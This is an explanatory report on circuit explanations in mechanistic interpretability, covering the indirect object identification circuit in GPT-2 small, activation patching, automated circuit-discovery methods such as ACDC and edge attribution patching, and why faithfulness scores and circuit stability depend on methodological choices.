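# From local circuits to whole models: what circuit explanations of neural networks establish

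## What a circuit explanation is

A circuit explanation describes how a neural network produces one specific behaviour, in terms of a small set of the network's internal parts and the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the computation a trained network performs by examining its internals. The field exists because developers don't write that computation themselves. They design a training process that adjusts the network's parameters until the outputs are good. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

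The circuits programme began with image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed studying InceptionV1, a vision network, at the scale of single neurons and weights, when most interpretability researchers were looking for simple explanations of whole networks. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that the basic units of a network are features, which are directions in its internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as a curve or a floppy ear. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to wheels in the lower part of its field of view and windows in the upper part, so a person can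 tell from the weights roughly how it detects a car.

Researchers who moved on to language models kept the word "circuit" but mostly used coarser units. They use the word to mean a subgraph of a model's computation that they claim accounts for a specified behaviour. They call this behaviour the task, and in practice they define it by a set of prompts and a score on the model's output.

### The transformer as a graph

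Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a stretch of text and scores every token that could come next. Tokens are the units of text the model reads, sometimes whole words and sometimes fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, reads "Colosseum" as four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The scores are called logits. A final normalising step turns them into probabilities, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. For this reason, circuit researchers often measure a logit difference, which is the score of the correct token minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

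The model keeps one long vector for each token position as it turns text into logits. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and its place in the text. A stack of layers then adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have written into it, and it does no processing of its own.

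Two kinds of component do the writing. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It compares a "query" computed at the receiving position with "keys" computed at that position and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to average a third set of vectors, the "values". The head then adds a transformed version of that average to the stream at the receiving position. (When researchers say a head "attends" to a word, they mean that this word gets a large weight.) Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of where to read from is separable from the choice of what to carry over, and the distinction matters for the circuit described below. An MLP block, the other kind of component, works on each position by itself and transforms whatever is there. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this:

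x(i+1) = x(i) + h(i,1) + … + h(i,H) + m(i)

Here x(i) is the stream entering layer i, the h terms are the outputs of that layer's H heads, and m(i) is the output of its MLP block. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream at each position into logits.

Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 reads an input that still contains what a head in layer 2 wrote, and the early head can affect the later one directly. The model can therefore be drawn as a graph, with every head and MLP block as a node and an edge wherever one component's output reaches another's input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so its graph includes 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a graph of this kind and define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph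 that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. They add that the definition depends on the method by design. A different subgraph may qualify if the graph is drawn or scored differently.

### Ablation and activation patching

A component's activation, the vector it produces on a given input, can suggest what the component does. To test whether the model's answer depends on that vector, researchers change it during a run and check whether the output changes.

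Ablation, the blunter way of doing this, replaces an activation with something that carries no information about the current prompt. Zero is the obvious choice, but it is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the activation having roughly its usual size. Using the mean over a reference set of prompts is less disruptive because it removes only what varies across those prompts. Resampling uses the component's value from another prompt.

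In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other prompt deliberately. For example, a capable model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome", and a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". The researcher runs the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation with the corresponding saved one. In Lincroft and colleagues' demonstration, the saved activation is the residual stream at the word "Tower" after layer 20, and the patched model completes the Colosseum prompt with "Paris". If the answer had stayed "Rome", the information that separates the two landmarks would have had to reach the output by some other route.

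A patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this by varying the Colosseum example. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence finds where the model represents the language, and may not affect the parts that recall facts. Swapping "city of" for "country of" finds the parts that select the attribute. Zeroing an activation disturbs all of these at once.

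The direction of copying also matters. Copying activations from the ordinary prompt into a run on the changed one (the counterfactual or "corrupted" prompt) tests which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests which are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy example to show that the two tests can give different answers. If a behaviour needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't bring it back, but damaging A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, and damaging A alone doesn't break it.

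Ablation also lets researchers run a circuit. They ablate every node outside the subgraph, give the model a prompt, and take the resulting logits as the circuit's output.

### The indirect object identification circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known example. It studies how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It gave the right name an average probability of 49%, with much of the rest going to other words.

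The task remains a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there is existing literature to compare with. It reports that GPT-2 small is 79.7% accurate. Wang and colleagues report 99.3%, but they count a prompt as correct whenever the model ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks another token above both, so the two numbers need not conflict.

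A person could solve the task by finding all the names, discarding any that occur twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that a circuit of 26 attention heads implements this procedure. They found the circuit by working backwards from the logits, identifying at each stage the heads that fed into those they had already found. The 26 heads fall into seven classes, listed here roughly in the order information flows through them.

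| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it is said to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | "went", the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" onto the following word |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | the second "John" | Find "went" through the copied information, and so also point back to the first "John" |
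| S-inhibition heads | 4 | the final "to" | Read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | the final "to" | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | the final "to" | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | the final "to" | Copy the name when the regular name movers are ablated |

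Twenty-six heads are 18% of the model's 144. Wang and colleagues also give a figure of 1.1%, counting each head only at the positions where it matters for the task.

The evidence for these roles is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues took the stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, passed it through the part of the head that determines what gets carried over, and checked whether the same name appeared among the top five tokens. It did more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This result describes the heads' weights and does not depend on the wording of an IOI sentence.

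Patching experiments on the S-inhibition heads separated two kinds of information: which name occurred twice, and where it first occurred. Patching in activations with the position reversed but the name correct changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favored "John" on average. Scrambling the name while keeping the position correct only lowered it to 2.45. The heads therefore mainly pass along a location. "Discard the duplicated name" is a fair summary of the effect, but the mechanism looks closer to "do not read from that place in the sentence".

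Other parts of the account are less complete. Wang and colleagues can only speculate about the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer and may keep the model from being confidently wrong. They did not work out how the induction heads' output comes to serve as a pointer. The circuit also includes no MLP blocks, which they left running unchanged throughout the main experiments. In a side test, removing a single block usually did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads do the task with help from MLP blocks whose contribution the study did not explain.

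### Four claims under one name

"We found the circuit for indirect object identification" can mean at least four things:

1. These parts suffice on these prompts, under this ablation.
2. This is how the model does the task.
3. This part does the same thing on every input.
4. The model as a whole works this way.

People slide between them easily, partly because a diagram of named heads and arrows looks the same whichever is meant.

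The ablation test measures whether the circuit is sufficient. GPT-2 small kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was held at its average value. The averages came from sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names, and the test sentences came from 15 templates. Changing either set of sentences could change the result. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that patching always relies on some distribution of prompts and supports no claims about behaviour outside it.

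Saying that a circuit is how the model does the task is a stronger claim than saying it is sufficient, because a set of parts can be enough without being what the model relies on, or all that it relies on. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running side by side, either of which could do the task alone. A researcher who found only one would have a circuit that passes the sufficiency test but a description that omits half the machinery. In real models, the alternative circuits may also differ in structure. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models on a simple copying task, and found structurally different circuits that appeared to carry out the same computation. They conclude that a single discovered circuit should not count as uniquely identifying the mechanism. They also point to work in which the IOI circuit fails on benign inputs. Even when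 the heads are correctly identified, the verbal explanation of what they do can be slightly wrong. The three-step procedure mentions only names, but positions turned out to account for most of the effect.

A head's role in one circuit may not be its role on every input, though a label such as "induction head" can suggest that it is. Induction heads are named for what they do with repeated text. Having seen A followed by B, they respond to a second A by raising the score of B. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of the four induction heads in their circuit do this on long strings of random tokens. In the IOI sentence, the same rule would raise the score of "went" after the second "John", which doesn't help with the task. The circuit instead uses the heads' output to mark a location. The heads therefore show the same attention pattern in both settings, but their output is used differently.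 Most of the circuit's name movers (regular, negative and backup) also affect the predicted token on those random strings. Sharkey and colleagues argue more broadly that networks do not divide naturally into their architectural parts, and that a single attention head can respond to several unrelated things. If they are right, there may be no short description of what a given head does.

The claim about the whole model would matter most for trusting or correcting an AI system. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. GPT-2 small will continue any text, but the IOI circuit concerns only sentences in which two people go somewhere and one hands the other an object.

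Olah and colleagues recognized from the start that statements about circuits are "much smaller in scope than overall model behavior". They were drawn to small circuits because such statements can be refuted: someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when its weights change. They hoped that with enough effort people could break statements about a model down into statements about its circuits, and that circuits might then become a foundation for the whole field. For that to work, circuits must still explain the model's behavior on prompts other than those used to find them, and their parts must keep the same roles when the task changes. A good score on 15 templates establishes neither. This report is about the gap between showing that some heads suffice on some prompts and knowing how a model works.

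## Defining the task and extracting a circuit

Most circuit studies follow a procedure that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that elicit it, and pick a score for the output. They also decide which units of the network to treat as nodes. Then they use patching experiments to discard the nodes and edges that don't matter, often repeating the process with different prompts or units. Software can now do the discarding, but researchers still make the earlier choices, which limit what the software can find.

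### Prompts, counterfactuals and scores

Researchers usually pick a behaviour with a short, predictable answer. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The score is the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to 17 and below.

Each prompt also needs a counterfactual version, and the choice of version determines what the experiment tests. For the IOI prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one option is to change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Another is to use three unrelated names, as Wang and colleagues did: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice in that sentence, so it has no right answer.

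The first option isolates how the model identifies which of the two names is repeated. Both prompts contain a repetition, so a head that only detects that some name has occurred twice behaves the same way in both, and patching it changes nothing. The prompts are also identical up to the second clause, and later tokens can't affect earlier activations, so every activation before that point is identical too. This counterfactual would therefore miss the contribution of the previous token heads in the IOI circuit, which act at the word "went". Using unrelated names reveals it, because every name then differs between the prompts and only one prompt contains a repetition.

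A third option is to swap the two names throughout, which gives "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The repeated name is then in the same position in both prompts. The S-inhibition heads mainly pass along that position, so most of their contribution would drop out of the comparison. All three counterfactuals are reasonable, but each would produce a different circuit for the same task.

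The choice of replacement prompt also changes the scale of the score. If a researcher patches in everything from a prompt whose answer is "John", the logit difference should go from about 3.5 to about −3.5. If the prompt uses unrelated names instead, the difference should fall to around zero, because nothing in that prompt favors either "Mary" or "John".

Writing such pairs takes work because the two prompts have to line up token by token. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) call this the practical bottleneck that has largely confined circuit discovery to a few standard tasks.

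The choice of score also affects which circuit a search finds. Logit difference is easy to interpret, but a subgraph can score higher on it than the full model. During one search on IOI, Conmy and colleagues saw the subgraph's logit difference range from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was 3.55. A search that tries to keep the logit difference high will also remove the negative name movers, since the score improves without them. They therefore prefer KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two match. It covers every possible next token, and it penalizes a subgraph for favoring the correct name more strongly than the model does. Even so, their searches recovered the negative heads only when they set the threshold for keeping an edge very low.

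### Components, neurons or learned features

Researchers have traditionally used heads and MLP blocks as the units of a circuit. There are few enough of them to name, and a researcher can patch each one separately. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level, counting a head's query, key and value inputs separately. But a whole MLP block is large for a single node. Knowing that an edge connects the block in layer 9 to the block in layer 10 gives a reader almost no idea what information passes between them.

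An MLP block expands its input into a longer vector, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back to the size of the residual stream. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. Many researchers believe that neurons make poor units of analysis because a concept may be spread over many of them, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to label, but whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret, and researchers have to train new autoencoders for each model.

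Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared units in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose between "like" and "likes" after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers". They selected nodes using 300 pairs of prompts and tested the resulting circuits on 40 others. They measured faithfulness, which is how much of the model's score remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated.

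Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP block's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, before the projection back to the residual stream, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute this to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately and so favors aligning meaningful quantities with single neurons during training. It does not act on the entries of the output vector in this way. With a better method for estimating importance, about 200 neurons reproduced nearly all of the logit difference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. SAE features did no better for the same number of nodes.

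This is good evidence that SAEs aren't necessary for finding small circuits, at least on a templated grammar task, but weaker evidence that people can read those circuits. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the automatic search returned 257 neurons, from which Arora and colleagues hand-picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. When they selected edges as well as neurons for subject-verb agreement, they needed roughly 100,000 edges to get above 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also ablate only the kind of unit being compared, so the attention heads keep running when the units are MLP neurons.

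### Removing edges one at a time

The most direct search method is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced. It starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the next node, and one of the edges that enter it.
2. Run the model with that edge set to its counterfactual value, along with every edge deleted so far.
3. Compare the output with the full model's. If the KL divergence has grown by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
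4. Continue until every edge has had its turn.

The remaining edges form the circuit, and a higher τ gives a smaller circuit. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. One search on IOI, using 50 sentences from a single template, took eight minutes on a high-end GPU. Searches that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

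ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, so the order in which it tests edges can affect the result. Suppose two edges carry the same information and either one is enough. Deleting the first does no harm while the second is in place, so ACDC deletes it. It must then keep the second. If it tested them in the reverse order, it would keep the first instead. Conmy and colleagues found one task where the order changed their results.

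They tested ACDC by checking how well it separated the edges of published circuits from all other edges, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI it reached 0.87 with KL divergence as the metric, but only 0.59 with logit difference. These figures depend on hand-drawn circuits, which probably include some irrelevant edges and lack some important ones. Two of their test cases avoid this problem because they are tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered these circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with values from counterfactual prompts. The search can therefore fail even on a network whose algorithm is fully known, though this result doesn't show that zeros are the better choice in general.

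### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC runs the model once for each edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, proposed edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The forward passes record what each edge carries on the original ("clean") prompt and on the counterfactual. The backward pass computes gradients, which give the rate at which the output score changes when the value on an edge changes slightly. The score of an edge e is

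score(e) = (e_counterfactual − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the output score and the gradient is taken at the clean prompt. In a real model, both factors are vectors and the dot multiplies them into a single number. The result is the change in L that patching the edge would cause if L followed a straight line. EAP ranks the edges by the absolute size of this number and keeps the top k.

A toy network shows where the straight line goes wrong. Three edges, A, B and C, feed the output, and each carries one number. All three are zero on the counterfactual prompt. The output score is

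L = 2A + 4·min(B, 1) + 3·max(0, C − 1)

On the clean prompt A = 1, B = 3 and C = 1.5, so L = 2 + 4 + 1.5 = 7.5.

| Edge | Gradient at the clean prompt | EAP score | EAP-IG score (5 steps) | True effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2.4 | −4 |
| C | 3 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −1.5 |

EAP estimates A's effect exactly because A's contribution is linear. B is well past the point where increasing it helps, so a small change has no effect and the gradient is zero, even though removing B entirely has a larger effect than removing A or C. C is just above its threshold, where the gradient is steep. EAP overestimates its effect because most of the fall from 1.5 to 0 happens below the threshold, where nothing changes. A researcher who keeps the two edges with the highest EAP scores will keep C and A and discard B, the most important edge.

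Syed and colleagues found errors of this kind in a small model that completes Python docstrings. EAP scores accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27). For one edge with an unusually high EAP score, they moved the activation gradually from its clean to its counterfactual value. The output score followed a curve, so EAP's straight-line estimate of the effect was too high. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the clean output as its score, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched, so every gradient there is zero.

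EAP nevertheless matched published circuits better than ACDC on two of the three tasks tested. But a circuit can contain nearly all the nodes of a published one and still lack a connection it needs to work. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) measured the faithfulness of the smallest EAP circuit for IOI that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found circuit, and found it was 0%. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than was 51% faithful.

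EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, addresses the gradient problem. (IG stands for integrated gradients.) It replaces the gradient at the clean prompt with an average of gradients at m points along the way from the counterfactual to the clean input:

score(e) = (e_counterfactual − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂e at step k, for k = 1, …, m

For edge B with five steps, the points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 4 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.8 and the score is −3 × 0.8 = −2.4. That's still some way from −4, but B now ranks first and C last, which is the correct order. Ten steps would give −3.6. Each step requires a backward pass. One common variant moves the input embeddings along the path and recomputes everything downstream, and another moves internal activations directly.

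EAP-IG improves on EAP in real models. With circuits of about 250 edges for subject-verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues got good faithfulness from EAP-IG and from actual patching, but poor faithfulness from EAP. They think EAP missed a crucial edge from the input to the first MLP block. RelP, a different method that helped Arora and colleagues find small neuron circuits, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on the prompt and treats the rest as linear. It needs only one backward pass, compared with ten in their EAP-IG-style baseline.

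All these scores treat edges individually. Learned masks select them together. Conmy and colleagues adapted one such method, Subnetwork Probing, which gives each component a mask value between 0 and 1. At 1 the component keeps its clean activation, at 0 it gets its counterfactual activation, and in between it gets a blend. Gradient descent adjusts the mask values, leaving the model's own weights alone, to minimise

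KL divergence from the full model + λ × (a penalty for keeping components)

and at the end the researcher rounds each value to 0 or 1. Edge-masking methods such as Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, which Makou and colleagues list alongside ACDC and EAP as a separate family, put the mask on the graph's edges. A mask can take account of the fact that two edges matter only in combination. But optimisation can also find a subnetwork that does the task in a model that never learned it. When Conmy and colleagues ran the search methods on networks with scrambled weights, Subnetwork Probing still managed to improve its objective, most clearly when it replaced activations with zeros. They took this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

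### From scores to a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG score each edge on each prompt, but a circuit is a single set of edges. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the usual way to turn these scores into a circuit. Researchers average each edge's score over all the prompts, rank the edges by their averages, and add edges from the top until the circuit reaches a target faithfulness on held-out prompts, generally at least 80%.

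Averaging hides how an edge's importance varies across prompts. Suppose one edge scores 4 on the first of four prompts and 0 on the others, and a second edge scores 1 on all four. Both average 1, so they rank equally, although the first may belong to a mechanism that the model uses only on certain sentences. An edge that scores 3 on half the prompts and −3 on the other half averages 0 and is left out of the circuit. The procedure always returns a single circuit, and Rai and colleagues show that this circuit can combine different mechanisms that the model uses on different prompts.

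The effect of patching an edge varies widely between prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured the exact effects for edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When the effects were estimated with EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Some of the variation is therefore real, and EAP's approximation adds more.

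### How much the circuit depends on the sample

Méloux and colleagues then tested how much this variation affects the finished circuit. For each model and task, they created 100 bootstrap samples by drawing prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until each sample was as large as the original. They extracted a circuit with EAP-IG using each sample, then compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

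| Task | Model | Mean overlap | Prompts where circuit and full model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Subject-verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |
| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
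| Subject-verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |

The overall mean overlap is 0.56. GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject-verb agreement probably means little, because the circuit found with the same method and settings appears to have only one edge. Excluding this score, the mean is 0.50. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.50 share two thirds of their edges.

Several of these circuits disagree with the model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so they haven't captured the behaviour, and it isn't surprising that the search returns a different one each time. But poor quality can't be the whole explanation, because the Greater-Than circuits for the Llama models disagree with the full model on only about a fifth of prompts, and their overlap is among the lowest in the table. The circuits are also small, mostly between 3 and 33 edges in the paper's comparison of settings, so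 replacing a few edges changes the index a lot. The index gives every edge equal weight, and Méloux and colleagues allow that a core of edges may be stable while the peripheral ones vary.

Circuits overlapped more when Méloux and colleagues generated fresh datasets (0.79) or reworded the prompts (0.80) than when they resampled the data (0.56). These averages aren't quite comparable, because the rewording experiment left out subject-verb agreement. Across the five model-task combinations common to all three experiments, the means are 0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for rewording. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than the choice of individual edges is to sampling noise. That's hard to accept as it stands, because a fresh dataset has sampling noise too. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the disagreement rate was 66% with resampled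 data and 15% with fresh data, so the experiments may have differed in more than how the prompts were drawn.

Changing the settings had a larger effect than changing the data. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the variant of EAP-IG that interpolates inputs gave a circuit of 20 edges, and the variant that interpolates activations gave one of 5. The two circuits shared one edge, an overlap of 0.042. They disagreed with the full model on 11% and 10% of prompts respectively, so neither is preferable on error rate. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the input-interpolating method differed only in how they aggregated scores and what they substituted for ablated activations. They gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges with 3 in common, and again nearly equal error rates. Méloux and colleagues varied many settings at once on Greater-Than in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Together,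 these circuits used 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and only 7 edges appeared in more than 80% of them.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers who report a circuit also report the mean overlap from at least 100 resamples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling the circuit stable. Only the apparent one-edge circuit in the table reaches that. Seth and colleagues, however, describe the circuits that EAP and its relatives produce as highly stable under resampling. The two groups may be measuring different things. Seth and colleagues' library stores scores for nodes or neurons, while Méloux and colleagues compared edges, and a set of heads can stay the same while the selected connections between them change.

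## Measuring faithfulness

Once a search has returned a circuit, researchers usually report its faithfulness as a fraction of the full model's score, using one of two formulas. Let m be the score on the task, usually the mean logit difference. Then m(G) is the score of the full model, m(C) is the score of the circuit running alone, and m(∅) is the score of the "empty circuit", meaning the model with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues used a simple ratio for IOI:

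m(C) / m(G)

The normalised score measures both quantities from the empty circuit instead:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model scores 3.0, the circuit 2.2 and the empty circuit −1.0. The simple ratio is 2.2/3.0, or 73%. The normalised score is 3.2/4.0, or 80%, because it measures both scores from −1.0 instead of zero.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, uses the normalised score because 0 and 1 then have fixed meanings. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the logit difference that full ablation removed, and 1 means it matches the model's logit difference. The normalised score and the simple ratio agree when the empty circuit's logit difference is about zero, as it is with unrelated names. With counterfactual prompts that reverse the answer, the empty circuit's logit difference is about −m(G).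 A circuit that can't tell the two names apart then gets 0% by the simple ratio but 50% by the normalised score, so a circuit described as "half faithful" may not do the task at all.

Both scores can exceed 1, because a circuit that leaves out parts such as the negative name movers can have a larger logit difference than the full model. In the example above, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.0 would get 133% by the simple ratio and 1.25 by the normalised score. If the aim is to explain the model, a normalised score of 1.25 is as far off as a score of 0.75.

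The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 2 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.5/2.25, or 67%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit scores substantially higher when the division comes first.

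### Six choices behind one percentage

Besides the formula, Miller and colleagues identify six choices that define the ablation itself.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Heads and MLP blocks, separate query, key and value inputs, neurons, or learned features |
| Type of component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, a value from another prompt, or noise |
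| Token positions | All positions alike, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Destroy the signal in an ordinary run, or restore it in a counterfactual run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

Similar tests of faithfulness can measure different things. A researcher can run the ordinary prompt and ablate every edge outside the circuit, or run the counterfactual prompt and restore the activations of the circuit's nodes. In both cases, the researcher checks whether the output is close to the full model's, but in the second, the restored signal can also travel along edges outside the circuit. (Ablating the circuit itself tests whether the model can do the task without it.) The choice between keeping nodes and ablating edges matters for a similar reason. If a researcher keeps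 a node, every later component can read its output, including components that the circuit diagram doesn't connect to it, and this can inflate the score. Ablating edges blocks those extra connections.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. That test, with means taken over about seven sentences per template, produced the published 87%. Miller and colleagues varied the procedure and found that the score moved:

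- Ablating edges instead of nodes raised it substantially.
- Resampling instead of averaging lowered it, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes.
- Treating all token positions alike lowered it consistently.
- Averaging over a larger set of sentences raised it steadily.

The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") than on those that mention it second.

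Edge ablation at the specified positions is the test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim, and it gives a median score well over 100%. The circuit as drawn produces a larger logit difference than the full model, so it presumably lacks something that reduces that difference. These results don't make the 87% wrong, but it depends on the test as well as the circuit, so a reader can't reproduce it from the circuit alone.

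Scores also varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Those extreme values probably reflect a small denominator more than the circuit's behavior. If the model's logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the ratio is 20,000%. The spread among ordinary prompts is harder to dismiss. A circuit can match the model on average because scores that are too high on some prompts offset scores that are too low on others, and Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case alongside the mean.

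Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity to the ablation method in two other published circuits. One completes Python docstrings in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers ablated nodes by resampling. Miller and colleagues write that the discoverers might have trusted the circuit much less if they had resampled edges, and more if they had replaced edges with their means. The other circuit, in Pythia 2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues ablated that whole model with means, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, no better than chance. When they resampled, it was right 0% of the time, because every replacement came from an athlete in a different sport and so introduced a wrong answer.

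### A known program with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained model, so nobody can say which of these scores is right. Miller and colleagues therefore used the two transformers on which Conmy and colleagues had tested ACDC, both compiled from known programs. One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

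One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses only the position codes that the edge carries, which mark each character's place in the sequence and are the same on every prompt. If a researcher resamples the edge, replacing its value with one from another prompt, the codes stay the same, nothing changes, and the edge doesn't count as part of the circuit. If the researcher sets the edge to zero, the codes disappear and the model fails, so the edge does count. Both answers are correct, so even knowing the full program doesn't settle whether the edge belongs in the circuit.

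This explains why ACDC did poorly on the compiled models when it used counterfactual values. Conmy and colleagues had compared its circuits with the edges that are necessary under zero ablation, even though the search used resampling. When Miller and colleagues instead used the edges that are necessary under resampling, ACDC recovered the circuits perfectly, as did two other search methods they had adapted to work on edges.

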